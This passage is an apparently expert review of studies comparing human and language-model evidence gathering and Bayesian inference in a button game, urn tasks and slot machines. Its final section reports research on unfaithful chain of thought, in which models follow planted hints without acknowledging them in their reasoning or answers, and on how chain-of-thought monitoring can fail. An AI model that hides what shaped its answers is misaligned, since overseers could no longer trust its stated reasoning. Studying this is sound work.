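To separate the two kinds of mistake, Guiomar and colleagues keep the observations that a player made and replace the player's final answer with the Bayesian one. Call the best possible success rate $S^*$, the player's actual rate $S$, and the rate with the replaced answers $S_B$. Then

$$S^*-S=\underbrace{(S^*-S_B)}_{\text{gathering loss}}+\underbrace{(S_B-S)}_{\text{inference loss}}$$

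If a player succeeds in 50% of games and a Bayesian would have succeeded in 60% with the same observations, the inference loss is 10 points and the gathering loss is 7.8.

These are averages over many games, because a bad press can turn out well by luck. In the printed game, the player departs from the optimal rule in rounds 3, 7 and 9. Before round 7, for instance, C was available and at 88%, but the player pressed A, which was at 8%. That press showed red and gave the first evidence for the button that turned out to be biased.

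The gathering loss is also calculated as if a perfect reasoner would use the observations, so it can differ from how much poor observations lower the player's own chance of winning. For example, a player who ignores every observation and guesses will be right 25% of the time. Better observations wouldn't change that, but the player can still have a gathering loss.

Inference loss covers both forming a belief and choosing an answer. A player could work out the posterior of the printed game exactly but then match probabilities, naming A 44% of the time, C 29%, and so on. This player would be right about 31% of the time instead of the 44% possible by always naming A, an inference loss of 13 points despite a perfect belief. Players in the button game never state a probability, so Guiomar and colleagues separate the two steps by fitting a model to the choices.

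As with the urns, conservatism that reduces the weight of all the evidence equally can't cause inference loss, because it never changes which button looks best. People who lose points at the final answer must lose them for another reason, such as forgetting earlier presses, giving a green too little weight relative to a red, or choosing inconsistently.

### What people and models lost

People succeeded in about 61% of games. They lost 1.5 points in gathering and 5.8 in inference, so they chose buttons almost optimally and lost most of their points when drawing a conclusion at the end. The eight reasoning models at high effort lost more in gathering than in inference, averaging 5.1 and 2.9 points. This puts their average success rate at about 60%, nearly the same as people's, so comparing success rates alone would miss the difference in how they play.

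For scale, 5.1 points is also what the best possible player would lose by having eight presses instead of ten.

| Player | Gathering loss, high effort | Inference loss, low effort | Inference loss, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 4.1 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 6.4 | 15.6 | 1.9 |
| grok-3-mini | 4.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6 | 22.8 | 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
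| gpt-oss-20b | 5.7 | 10.4 | about 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 18.8 | about 4.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | 7.8 | 21.5 | 5.8 |

At high effort, six of the eight models had a significantly lower inference loss than people, and the other two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5, were about level with people. Every model was worse than people at gathering evidence in every condition, and the difference was significant in every case except Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort. The two skills weren't closely related. GPT-5 was worse at gathering than the smaller GPT-5 mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the eight at gathering but one of the weaker ones at the final answer.

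Moving from low to high reasoning effort reduced inference loss by 10.9 points on average, but gathering loss by only 3.0. The models started well behind people on inference and ended ahead of them. On gathering, they got closer to human performance but still fell well short of it.

Models also benefited more from longer games when they reasoned at high effort. Their estimated success rate rose by an average of 40.0 points between two presses and 15, close to the optimal player's gain of 41.7 points. Models with short chains of thought gained about 11 points, and those that answered in one token gained about 3. Most of the single-token models did roughly as badly after 15 presses as after two.

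Training on human choices did not make up for a lack of extended reasoning in this experiment. Two of the models were versions of Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in a large collection of psychology experiments. Without extended reasoning, both lost about 26 points more than people did in inference.

Individual people's success rates ranged from about 37% to 77%, with most between 55% and 67%. Luck could explain why the highest rate exceeds the 67.8% optimum. Over 100 games, the success rate of someone playing the optimal strategy would vary by chance with a standard deviation of nearly 5 points, so one score of 77% among 46 people isn't surprising.

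### Is the gain in gathering really small?

Guiomar and colleagues describe the improvement in gathering as modest. It is modest in points, but even bad gathering can't lower the score by much. When they spoiled one part of the optimal player at a time, spoiling its gathering lowered its score by about 7 points, and spoiling its final choice lowered it by about 39. Relative to those ranges, a gain of 3.0 points in gathering is at least as impressive as a gain of 10.9 in inference.

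The same limited range explains their finding that, across the 36 conditions, success correlates at −0.99 with inference loss but only −0.70 with gathering loss. Success is the optimum minus the two losses, and inference loss varies much more between models, so its correlation with success is almost inevitably close to −1. The stronger correlation doesn't show that gathering matters less in general.

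Two other comparisons support the original description. At low effort the models lost about 8.1 points in gathering and 13.9 in inference, so high effort eliminated nearly four fifths of the inference loss but little more than a third of the gathering loss. Guiomar and colleagues also scored the presses directly, dividing the posterior of the pressed button by that of the likeliest available one:

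$$G_t=\frac{p_{t-1}(\text{button pressed})}{p_{t-1}(\text{likeliest available button})}$$

In round 3 of the printed game, all four buttons were available. The player pressed B, which was at 16%, while C was at 52%, so the score for that round is 16/52, or 0.31. A player who follows the optimal rule always scores 1. The models' average rose from 0.668 at low effort to 0.754 at high effort, which closed about a quarter of the gap to 1. People followed the rule more closely than the high-effort models, especially when the most likely button was unavailable.

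So high effort improves gathering, for some models by a lot. At low effort, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost without regard to the evidence, and the posterior probability of the button it pressed stayed near 25%. At high effort, that probability rose to 61% by the end of 15-round games. But the eight models' average gathering loss at high effort was still more than three times that of people, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the human level.

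The statistical evidence that the two gains differ is reasonable, though not overwhelming. The 95% interval for the difference is 3.5 to 12.4 points. It is based on eight models, four from OpenAI and two from Google, so they are less independent than eight models from different developers would be.

### More tokens for the step that improved less

Guiomar and colleagues counted tokens for gpt-oss-20b and found that it wrote more before each press than before the final answer. At high effort, it wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens before a press and 2,000 to 5,000 before the final answer. If the amount of writing explained the asymmetry, gathering should have improved more.

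They infer that reasoning specifically helps models combine evidence. The token counts come from one model and can't show what the tokens were used for, but they make it unlikely that the number of tokens alone explains the result.

The asymmetry is odd because both steps need the same calculation. The final answer is the most likely button, and the best press is the most likely button still available. A model that can calculate the posterior after the last round could also have calculated it before each press.

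The two prompts differ in how much guidance they give. The final prompt asks which button is biased, which makes clear what to calculate. The prompt before each press only asks which button the model chooses, so the model has to work out what makes a press useful. It could write thousands of tokens following a plan that sounds sensible but is inferior, such as testing all the buttons equally often. If this is the explanation, the models struggle to find the strategy, not to carry it out. An inexpensive experiment could test this by stating the rule in the prompt, which should remove most of the gathering loss.

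### How fair the comparison is

People couldn't press an unavailable button, because the graphical interface didn't allow it. Models could, and they sometimes replied with something other than a letter from A to D. Such replies were more common before presses than at the final answer, and were rarer at high effort. A wasted round matters more in a short game, because the third press adds 6.8 points to the best possible success rate, while the fifteenth adds only 1.5.

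Some of the models' gathering loss therefore comes from failing to follow the interface's rules rather than from poor judgment about evidence. When Guiomar and colleagues left out every game with an invalid press, high effort reduced inference loss by 10.4 points and gathering loss by 3.9. The gap between these reductions is smaller than before, at 6.5 points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.043. A one-sided test only looks for a difference in the expected direction, and a two-sided test would give about 0.086. The asymmetry probably doesn't come from invalid presses, but the evidence for it is weaker without those games.

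The conditions also differed in ways that could favour either side. Models could reread every earlier observation in the prompt, which gave them an advantage at the final answer over anyone playing from memory. People played 100 games in a row with feedback after each, so they had time to learn a good way of choosing buttons. The prompt of the printed game contains no earlier games, so the models may generally have started each game without such practice. If so, part of the human advantage in gathering evidence may come from experience.

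A model that has to answer in a single token can't write down a count of reds and greens, so its poor score may reflect that restriction as much as any lack of ability. Comparing low with high effort avoids this problem, but even at low effort the models wrote something before answering, so the comparison measures the effect of more reasoning rather than the effect of reasoning compared with none.

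Grok-3-mini, a small reasoning model from xAI, had an inference loss of 1.7 points at low effort, lower than people's, and 2.0 at high effort. Perhaps its low setting already allowed all the reasoning that the final answer needs. For the other seven models, high effort reduced the loss by an average of 12.6 points. Claude Sonnet 4, which had no high-effort condition, also beat people on inference, with a loss of 3.0. Strong inference in this game therefore doesn't require the high-effort setting, even if most of the models needed it.

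The experiment also used the same settings throughout: four buttons, a 90% bias against 50%, and the same rate of disappearance. Guiomar and colleagues acknowledge that other settings could change both the best strategy and the effect of reasoning. The models all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models might well gather evidence better, so the finding that no model matched people doesn't establish a limit on language models in general.

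### The February version and the current one

In an earlier version of the paper, released in February 2026, Guiomar and colleagues used a small neural network as the "near-optimal" reference player. They trained it on the game for five million steps, rewarding it for correct final answers and penalising it for pressing unavailable buttons. The current version replaces the network with the exact calculation of the optimum.

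The change improves the paper but has little effect on its main comparisons. Inference loss doesn't depend on the reference player. A slightly imperfect reference player makes every player's gathering loss too small by the same amount, so the differences between people and models, or between low and high effort, stay the same.

The claims about human likeness have become more restrained since the February version, which described the models' trajectories as "strikingly human-like" and compared them with the most skilled quarter of participants. The current version pools all participants and says that reasoning moves models towards human-like regimes. That claim rests mainly on parameters fitted to the choices. Splitting the loss between the two steps supports it only partly, because most high-effort models were better than people at one step and worse at the other.

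The printed instructions also differ between versions. The February instructions described one cue (the paper's word for a button) as showing "one color" 90% of the time, without naming the colour, and the final question was which cue had the "highest ratio of RED". The current instructions name red as the favoured colour, and the final question is which cue was biased towards it. The February question is about proportions, so a model that followed it exactly would choose a cue that showed red on its only press over one that showed red on eight of nine presses. If any of the models received that wording, some of their inference loss would come from answering the question as written.

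The 2026 website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists an oral presentation titled *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*. It reports the same experiment, so it does not independently confirm the results.

### Asking questions instead of pressing buttons

Some evidence from other tasks suggests that models are better at using information they are given than at seeking it out. *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (2025) introduced AR-Bench, a benchmark in which a model starts with incomplete information and has to ask questions to get the rest. It found that models did much worse at this "active" reasoning than at reasoning from information already provided. Searching through a tree of possible questions, or training the models further, brought only modest gains.

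This fits the pattern in the button game, but the two results measure different things. Someone who asks poor questions has less evidence to reason from, so a low score on an active task could come from poor questions, poor conclusions, or both. The button game separates the two by comparing conclusions with those a Bayesian would draw from the same observations. This is possible because the game's probabilities are known exactly, which is rarely true of questions in ordinary language.

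*Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) partly closes this gap with a task called Optimal Question Asking, in which the model asks questions to identify a hidden choice. The researchers calculate the smallest expected number of questions needed, again by working backwards. They are interested in assistants whose users leave out a constraint or a preference. Such an assistant can act at once and risk being wrong, or ask first, which takes tokens, time and some of the user's patience.

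The button game doesn't test that decision, because its players get a fixed number of presses with no penalty for using them. They choose where to look but not whether to keep looking. A player who gathers evidence well in the game might still stop too early, or ask far too many questions, when each question carries a penalty.

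## Models of the decision process fitted to choices

Two players of the four-button game can lose the same number of points on the final answer for different reasons. One remembers every press but sometimes names a button that isn't the most likely. The other always names the button that seems most likely but has partly forgotten the early presses. Their choices still follow different patterns, because showing the same colours in a different order changes the forgetful player's answers but not the erratic player's chance of naming each button.

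To use such patterns, researchers write a formula for the probability of each possible choice, with adjustable parameters for things like forgetting. They then search for the parameter values that make the player's actual choices most probable. This works only if different values lead to different choices. If a player presses and answers at random, researchers can't estimate how well the player remembers the evidence, however many games they observe, because the player's memory doesn't affect the choices.

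Fitting a formula can also detect only the processes that the formula includes. A player who always names the button with the highest proportion of reds follows a strict rule, but will look partly random if the formula has no term for that rule.

### A formula for the button game

Guiomar and colleagues start from the correct posterior and let the player distort it. The player's memory after $t$ presses is a weighted sum of the evidence from each press:

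$$h_t=\sum_{u=1}^{t}w_{t,u}\,\Delta h_u,\qquad w_{t,u}=\begin{cases}e^{-\beta(t-u)} & \beta>0\\ 1 & \beta=0\\ e^{\beta(u-1)} & \beta<0\end{cases}$$

Here $h_t$ holds one number per button, and $\Delta h_u$ is the change that press $u$ makes to the logarithm of the posterior, relative to the average of the four buttons. A red raises the pressed button's value by 0.59 compared with the others, and a green lowers it by 1.61. When the memory parameter $\beta$ is zero, every press keeps its full weight. A positive $\beta$ gives more weight to recent presses, which Guiomar and colleagues call forgetful, and a negative $\beta$ gives more weight to early ones, which they call stubborn.

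In the 15-press game in the paper's appendix, even modest values of $\beta$ change the answer. The table shows the probability that three players would give to each button at the end.

| $\beta$ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (stubborn) | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| 0 (perfect) | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 (forgetful) | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

The stubborn player favours C, because C showed red in rounds 1, 2, 5 and 6 and its two greens came later. The forgetful player counts A's green in the last round heavily against A, and favours B, because B's only green came in round 3 and its only red came in round 13.

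The memory then determines the final answer:

$$P(\text{name }i)\propto\omega_i\,e^{\kappa_f h_{T,i}}$$

The sharpness $\kappa_f$ controls how strongly the answer depends on the memory, $T$ is the number of presses in the game, and $\omega_i$ is a preference for a letter regardless of the evidence. A player with a $\kappa_f$ of zero ignores the evidence. With perfect memory and no favourite letter, a $\kappa_f$ of 1 produces probability matching, so the player would name A in 44% of such games, compared with 57% at 1.7 and 99% at 10.5.

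$\kappa_f$, which Guiomar and colleagues describe as the step from belief to choice, can also reflect errors in the belief. A player who treats all the evidence as half as strong as it is gives the same answers as one who weighs it correctly but chooses half as sharply as the first. The formula contains only the product of evidence weight and choice sharpness, so fitting it to choices can't distinguish conservatism (underweighting the evidence) from noisy choice.

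Presses depend on the same memory, with a different sharpness and two more terms:

$$P(\text{press }i)\propto\omega'_i\,\exp\!\left(m\,\frac{n_t}{T}\,h_{t-1,i}+\gamma\,r_i-\theta\,o_i\right)$$

The gathering gain $m$ controls how closely presses follow the evidence. It is multiplied by $n_t/T$, where $n_t$ is one plus the number of valid observations so far, so presses are nearly random at first and follow the evidence more closely later. The term $r_i$ is 1 for the last button pressed, so $\gamma$ measures the tendency to repeat a press. The term $o_i$ is 1 for an unavailable button, so $\theta$ measures how well the player avoids them. A separate set of letter preferences, $\omega'_i$, applies to presses.

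### How far to trust the fits

Guiomar and colleagues fitted the formula to 38 players: the optimal player, all people pooled together, and the 36 model conditions. For every player, the formula predicted games left out of the fit better than a baseline that used only how often the player chose each letter. The average gain corresponds to making a game's choices about 540 times as probable as under the baseline.

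The gain is measured against a weak baseline, and much of it probably comes from simple regularities, such as repeating a press or avoiding unavailable buttons. It was slightly larger for GPT-4o mini, which lost 23 points at the final answer, than for GPT-5 at high effort, which lost 1.9. The test shows that the formula captures something about the choices, but not that it describes the process better than a rival theory would.

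Guiomar and colleagues ran more demanding checks. They simulated games with the fitted values, refitted the formula to those games, and generally recovered the values they had put in. Losses in games simulated from the fits correlated with the real losses at 0.95 for inference and 0.75 for gathering, so the formula describes gathering less well.

They also distorted one parameter of the optimal player at a time. Lowering $\kappa_f$ increased only the inference loss, and lowering $m$ increased only the gathering loss. Distorting memory in either direction increased the inference loss by 17 to 21 points and the gathering loss by 3 to 4. The parameters therefore affect the two losses differently, at least near the optimum.

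When a player is nearly random, its choices reveal much less about its memory, and Guiomar and colleagues warn against interpreting $\beta$ in such cases. The formula multiplies the memory by $\kappa_f$ or $m$ before it affects a choice, so when those are close to zero, almost any memory fits the choices. Apertus 70B, an open model that performed near chance, has a $\beta$ of −1.85 but a $\kappa_f$ of 0.01, so we can infer almost nothing from that $\beta$ about how the model would remember evidence if it used it.

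A problem also arises for gpt-oss-20b at low effort, which wasn't near chance. Its fitted $\beta$ is −2.34, which gives the second press a tenth of the weight of the first and the third a hundredth. Its $\kappa_f$ is 0.25. A player with those values would succeed in fewer than 30% of games, but the model succeeded in about 46%. The formula uses the same memory for choosing presses and giving the final answer, and a game has 8.5 presses on average but only one final answer. The presses may therefore have determined $\beta$, even if the resulting memory predicts the final answers badly. The published values are also averages over three fits, which may have differed. Either way, the fitted values for this condition don't describe how the model reached its answers.

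### What changes at high effort

High effort raised $\kappa_f$ in all eight reasoning models, from an average of 0.87 to 1.80. If one button is twice as likely as another, a player with a $\kappa_f$ of 0.87 prefers it 65% of the time, and a player with a $\kappa_f$ of 1.80 prefers it 78% of the time. $\beta$ also moved closer to zero in seven of the eight models. The habit of repeating the last press mostly weakened, with average $\gamma$ falling from 0.69 to 0.13. Letter preferences weakened less. Without any evidence, a high-effort model would name A about 39% of the time and D about 14%, while people would name A 26% of the time and D 24%.

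Differences in $\kappa_f$ account for 63% of the variance in inference loss across the 36 model conditions. Guiomar and colleagues predicted the loss from six parameters, which together explain 88% of the variance, and calculated each parameter's share by averaging its contribution over the orders in which the parameters could be added. The 63% figure is a useful summary but only a weak explanation, because $\kappa_f$ and inference loss both come from the same final answers. A model that often names an unlikely button will have a low $\kappa_f$ and a high loss, whatever causes it to choose that way.

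Memory accounts for 27% of the variance in gathering loss, while $m$, the parameter designed to describe gathering, accounts for only 8%.

Training on human choices didn't give Centaur human-like parameter values. Both versions performed near chance and no better than comparable Llama models. The larger version had a $\kappa_f$ of 0.07, the same as Llama 3.3 70B, so its final answers hardly depended on the evidence. Its memory parameter $\beta$ was 0.06, close to the human value of 0.08, but this similarity means little when the evidence had so little effect on its answers. It also had an extreme preference for the letter A.

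This result shows that a model that imitates people in many experiments won't necessarily do so in a new one. Centaur had to answer in a single token, so the result leaves open how well training on human choices would work when combined with reasoning.

### Towards people or towards the optimum?

Guiomar and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning moves models' fitted parameters towards the human range. But people play this game fairly well, so if a model starts far below both people and the optimal player, any improvement brings it closer to both. Only a parameter on which people and the optimal player differ can show whether the model is becoming more human-like or moving closer to optimal play, and even then it depends on where the model starts.

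| Player | $\beta$, low → high effort | $\kappa_f$, low → high effort | $m$, low → high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal player | −0.004 | 10.51 | 3.76 |
| People | 0.081 | 1.71 | 1.74 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.101 → −0.019 | 1.23 → 1.99 | 0.60 → 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | −0.037 → −0.005 | 0.67 → 2.06 | 0.15 → 0.63 |
| grok-3-mini | −0.012 → 0.013 | 1.71 → 1.94 | 0.67 → 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.255 → −0.056 | 0.70 → 1.74 | 0.61 → 0.62 |
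| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.071 → −0.037 | 0.54 → 1.61 | 0.51 → 0.79 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.089 → −0.013 | 1.18 → 1.61 | 0.42 → 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −2.337 → −0.047 | 0.25 → 1.60 | 2.04 → 0.45 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.224 → −0.020 | 0.66 → 1.88 | 0.31 → 0.57 |

The models' forgetfulness ends up near the optimum of zero rather than at the human value. People are slightly forgetful, and in a 15-press game they give the first press about a third of the weight of the last. At high effort, all eight models are closer to zero than to the human value, and seven are slightly on the stubborn side of zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.5 started out more forgetful than people, passed the human value and stopped near zero. Models can reread every observation in the prompt, so it isn't surprising that they lack a weakness that probably comes from human memory.

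The $\kappa_f$ values fit the human-like description better. Those of the high-effort models all lie between 1.60 and 2.06, near the human value of 1.71 and far below the optimal player's 10.51. But several kinds of error can produce the same $\kappa_f$, including conservatism, noisy choice and a consistent but wrong rule. The human value also pools data from 46 people, so it may reflect a mixture of sharp and erratic players rather than a typical person. On average, the high-effort models lost only half as many points as people at the final answer, despite having a similar $\kappa_f$.

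The gathering gain $m$ can't show whether models move towards people or towards the optimum. Apart from the unreliable low-effort value for gpt-oss-20b, every model's $m$ is below both the human and optimal values, so an increase moves it towards both.

The best test is a model that starts between people and the optimum, because it has to move away from one to approach the other. Leaving aside gpt-oss-20b again, the table has only two such cases. At low effort, Gemini 2.5 Pro's $\beta$ was nearly human, and grok-3-mini's $\kappa_f$ was almost exactly the human value. At high effort, both moved away from people and towards the optimum, though Gemini's $\beta$ went slightly past it. Two cases without published margins of error are weak evidence, but neither supports the idea that reasoning moves models towards people as such.

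The models' repetition habit also moved closer to both people's and the optimal player's. Their average $\gamma$ fell from 0.69 to 0.13, close to people's 0.06. The optimal player's fitted $\gamma$ is 0.65, which would suggest that the models moved away from it, but its true value is zero because it repeats a press only when the evidence favours that button. The formula assumes that early presses are nearly random, so it can't reproduce a player who follows the evidence from the second press onwards. After one red in a 15-press game with all four buttons available, the real optimal player would always press the same button again, but the fitted one would do so only about 46% of the time. The high fitted $\gamma$ probably makes up part of the difference.

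### Two cages and two kinds of error

Mu and colleagues try to separate belief from choice, which $\kappa_f$ can't do. The experiments they reanalysed used bingo cages instead of urns. In the California version, six balls were drawn from a cage in which either two thirds or one half of the balls were marked. The prior probability of the two-thirds cage was one third, one half or two thirds.

Someone can ignore base rates completely and still score high on efficiency here. A Bayesian picks the first cage after at least five marked balls when its prior is one third, four when it is one half, and three when it is two thirds. Someone who ignores the prior always uses a cut-off of four. They differ from the Bayesian only on a few close calls, and would reach 96% of the Bayesian's efficiency if the three priors were equally common. Their neglect is clear from their cut-off, which stays the same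 for all three priors.

An earlier analysis by the economists Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether estimated such cut-offs directly and assumed that people otherwise guess at a constant rate. Mu and colleagues object that people should guess more on close calls than on obvious ones, and that a cut-off estimated for one prior doesn't apply to another. Their own formula first describes the belief, $\pi$:

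$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=a+c\,\log(\text{likelihood ratio})+d\,\log(\text{prior odds})+\nu$$

This is Grether's rule, with its weights $c$ on the evidence and $d$ on the prior, plus a lean towards one cage, $a$, and a random calculation error, $\nu$. The belief then leads to a choice:

$$P(\text{choose A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{(1-2\pi)/s}}$$

The noise parameter $s$ describes errors in choosing. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and an $s$ of 0.5, a participant who is certain that the cage is A still picks B 12% of the time. A conservative participant, who underuses the evidence but chooses without noise, gets the obvious cases right and never picks A when B seems more likely. Because of this difference, fitting the model can separate underused evidence from noisy choice.

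However, the separation depends on the assumed shape of the noise. In Guiomar and colleagues' formula, strong enough evidence overcomes any noise, so the same errors on obvious cases would need another explanation. The participants who reported probabilities instead of picking a cage gave more direct evidence about their beliefs.

The results for language models are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2022 to 2024. GPT-3.5 was 12.1% less efficient than people in the experiment with choices from the University of Wisconsin, and 21.9% less efficient in the experiment that asked for probabilities. GPT-4 was about level with people. GPT-4o was 1% and 3.5% more efficient in the two experiments. In a limited test, o1, an early reasoning model, was close to perfect.

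Mu and colleagues also read the models' written answers. GPT-3.5 often ignored the prior, GPT-4 usually invoked Bayes' rule but made mistakes in the algebra, and GPT-4o mostly applied the rule correctly. GPT-4's efficiency was therefore human-like partly because of algebra mistakes, which needn't resemble the biases behind people's errors. GPT-4o exceeded human efficiency. The models also differed in training and size, so comparing them can't show what reasoning contributed.

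### Exploring slot machines

People playing a row of slot machines have to choose between the machine that has paid best and one they know less about. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models make this choice. It used existing data from 45 people who played two machines with fixed average payouts for ten rounds at a time, and from 31 people who played four machines whose payouts drifted over 300 rounds. Models from the ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families played the same games, either answering directly or writing out their reasoning when prompted to. A reasoning model from each family also played.

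The formula has the same general form as the one for the button game:

$$P(\text{choose }k)\propto\exp\{s\,(Q_k+\varphi S_k+b\,I_k)\}$$

Here $Q_k$ is an ideal learner's estimate of machine $k$'s payout, $S_k$ is the learner's uncertainty about that estimate, and $I_k$ is 1 if the player chose machine $k$ last time. A low $s$ means more random exploration, unlike in the previous formula. The parameter $\varphi$ measures directed exploration, which means choosing a machine because its payout is uncertain, and $b$ measures the tendency to repeat the last choice.

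In the two-machine game, the uncertainty about a machine falls from 10 points to about 3 after one try. People's $\varphi$ was 1.08, which gives an untried machine a bonus of 10.8 points and a machine tried once about 3.2. The table compares models that answered directly with the reasoning models. Regret here is the total for a whole game, in points.

| Player | $\varphi$, two machines | $\varphi$, four machines | Regret, two machines | Regret, four machines |
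|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.08 | 0.88 | 11.3 | 1,509 |
| ChatGPT, direct → reasoning | −0.26 → 2.56 | −7.98 → −4.19 | 13.5 → 14.1 | 3,599 → 1,804 |
| Gemini, direct → reasoning | −0.56 → 1.67 | −5.42 → −2.76 | 10.7 → 15.7 | 3,248 → 1,504 |
| DeepSeek, direct → reasoning | −0.22 → 3.61 | −4.42 → −2.46 | 10.9 → 14.0 | 3,089 → 1,532 |

In the game with two machines, thinking gave $\varphi$ the same sign as people's, but only Gemini moved closer to people. The ChatGPT and DeepSeek reasoning models overshot so far that they ended up further from people than the models that answered directly. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that thinking makes the models more human-like. The extra exploration didn't improve the scores. Regret rose for all three models, though for ChatGPT the difference is within the margin of error. In a ten-round game, a player has little time to benefit from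 exploring.

The overshoot also depends on whether the formula includes the repetition term. Without it, people's $\varphi$ is 0.87 and the reasoning models' values are 1.56, 1.34 and 2.01. ChatGPT is then closer to people, while DeepSeek is about as far from them as before. The formula with the repetition term predicts these two reasoning models' choices better, so the less human-like result has stronger support.

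With four machines, reasoning roughly halved regret. Gemini's reasoning model did as well as people, but the decision process fitted to its choices was quite different. People favoured uncertain machines, while the model seemed to avoid them.

It is less clear whether the model avoided uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues also fitted the formula to UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty. With two machines its $\varphi$ was 1.40, as expected, but with four drifting machines it was −9.98. The formula assumes that players know how the payouts drift, so the uncertainty it calculates for a neglected machine keeps growing. UCB assumes fixed payouts, so it has less reason to return to that machine. A player that ignores a machine because its payout seems settled can therefore make the same choices as one that avoids it because its payout is uncertain. The language models may also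 have treated the payouts as fixed, since Zhang and colleagues found that both they and UCB committed to particular machines early on. The negative values are better evidence that the models failed to account for the drift than that they avoided uncertainty.

The prompts also began by telling each model that it was "a real human agent". All the models received this instruction, so it can't by itself explain why reasoning changed their choices. But a model that reasons before choosing may follow the instruction more closely.

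### Where the three studies agree

In all three studies, models that were more capable or reasoned more extensively made choices that depended more systematically on the evidence. The size of reasoning's effect is clearest in the button game, where the same models played at two levels of effort. Zhang and colleagues' reasoning models also differed from the others in training, but simply asking a model to think aloud also raised $\varphi$ in the two-machine game for all three families.

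The studies also agree that models don't generally stop at the human value. GPT-4o passed people's efficiency with the cages, two models passed people's $\beta$ on the way to accurate memory, and all three reasoning models passed people's $\varphi$ with two slot machines. The main exception is the button game's $\kappa_f$, which was similar for models and people. Passing people brought models closer to the optimum with the cages and the button memory. With the slot machines, however, it meant exploring more than the short game rewarded, so reasoning can make a model less like people without making it better.

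## Whether the written reasoning reports how the answer was reached

Fitting a formula to a model's choices is an indirect way to work out how it decides. A model that reasons before answering also writes what looks like a direct account, though this may be unfaithful. Guiomar and colleagues print two such accounts from the four-button game. Both are by the small open model gpt-oss-20b and cover the same 15 presses, one written at low reasoning effort and the other at high.

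### Two accounts of one game

By the end of the game, button A had shown three reds and one green, and button C had shown five reds and two greens. A was the most likely button, at 44%. At low effort, the model's whole chain of thought was "We saw C twice both RED. So C likely biased. Return C."

This sentence misstates the evidence, because the record contains seven presses of C. The model was probably referring to the first two rounds, in which C showed red twice, though C also showed red in rounds 5 and 6. If it meant the first two rounds, the text matches the $\beta$ fitted to this model at low effort, which gives the first press far more weight than any later one. But that fit describes the model's final answers badly. C also had the most reds of any button, so the model could instead have chosen C from a rough, unwritten tally of the whole record and then written the sentence to justify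 its answer.

At high effort the model listed every round, calculated each button's share of reds, and chose A because 75% is higher than 71%. This shortcut gives the same answer as Bayes' rule here, but it can fail when one button has far fewer presses than another. For example, if one button has shown red on its only press, another has shown red on six of seven presses, and the other two are unpressed, the shortcut favours the first button. Bayes' rule gives that button a probability of only 0.17, compared with 0.64 for the second.

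Later in the same text, the model calculated how often a 50/50 button would produce at least as many reds. It got 31% for A's record and 28% for C's, though an addition error made the second figure wrong (it should be 23%). By that measure C is the better candidate, because a 50/50 button would produce that many reds less often. The measure ignores how unlikely C's two greens would be with a 90% button. The model still chose A and gave no real reason for preferring the share of reds to its own calculation.

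The model also wrote that it didn't know whether the biased button favoured red or green. The printed prompt specifies red, but the instructions in the February version of the paper did not, so the model either misread its prompt or was given the older wording.

Guiomar and colleagues suggest that traces like these show the model explicitly combining the evidence. The longer text contains a count of every press, but reading it can't establish whether the count produced the answer. To test that, researchers have to change something and see what happens to the answer or the text.

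### Planting a cause

One method is the hint test, versions of which date back to at least 2023. Researchers ask a question with and without a remark such as "I think the answer is A", find cases in which the remark changed the answer, and check whether the chain of thought acknowledges it.

Because answers vary between runs, a model that picks A after the hint might have picked A without it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, allow for this with a formula from epidemiology:

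$$R=\frac{p_{\text{with}}-p_{\text{without}}}{p_{\text{with}}}$$

The two probabilities are the model's chances of answering A with and without the hint. If they are 50% and 20%, $R$ is 0.6, so the hint influenced at least 60% of the A answers. The researchers then divide the share of A answers whose chain of thought reports the influence by $R$, and cap the result at 1. If 30% report it, the score is 0.5. A score below 1 means that the model did not report the hint's influence in some of the answers it affected. A score of 1 doesn't prove that the model's reports are accurate, because a model that called everything in the prompt influential would also score 1.

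Results from hint tests vary widely. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models that relied on hints acknowledged it less than 20% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight reasoning model, and checked both the chain of thought and the visible answer for acknowledgment.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
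|---|---|
| Both chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A reader would therefore find a mention of the hint in almost 88% of cases by reading the chain of thought, but in about 33% by reading only the answer. These figures count keyword references, however, and a chain of thought can mention a hint without stating that the model followed it. If a model writes "the user suggests A, but I should check" and then answers A, a keyword search would count that as an acknowledgment.

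The scoring method can greatly change the measured rate of faithfulness. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the overall rate was 69.7% with the language model Sonnet as judge and 82.6% with an automated pipeline based partly on text matching. For hints that encouraged the model to agree with the user, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Rates from different studies therefore can't be used to compare models unless the studies used the same hints and scoring method.

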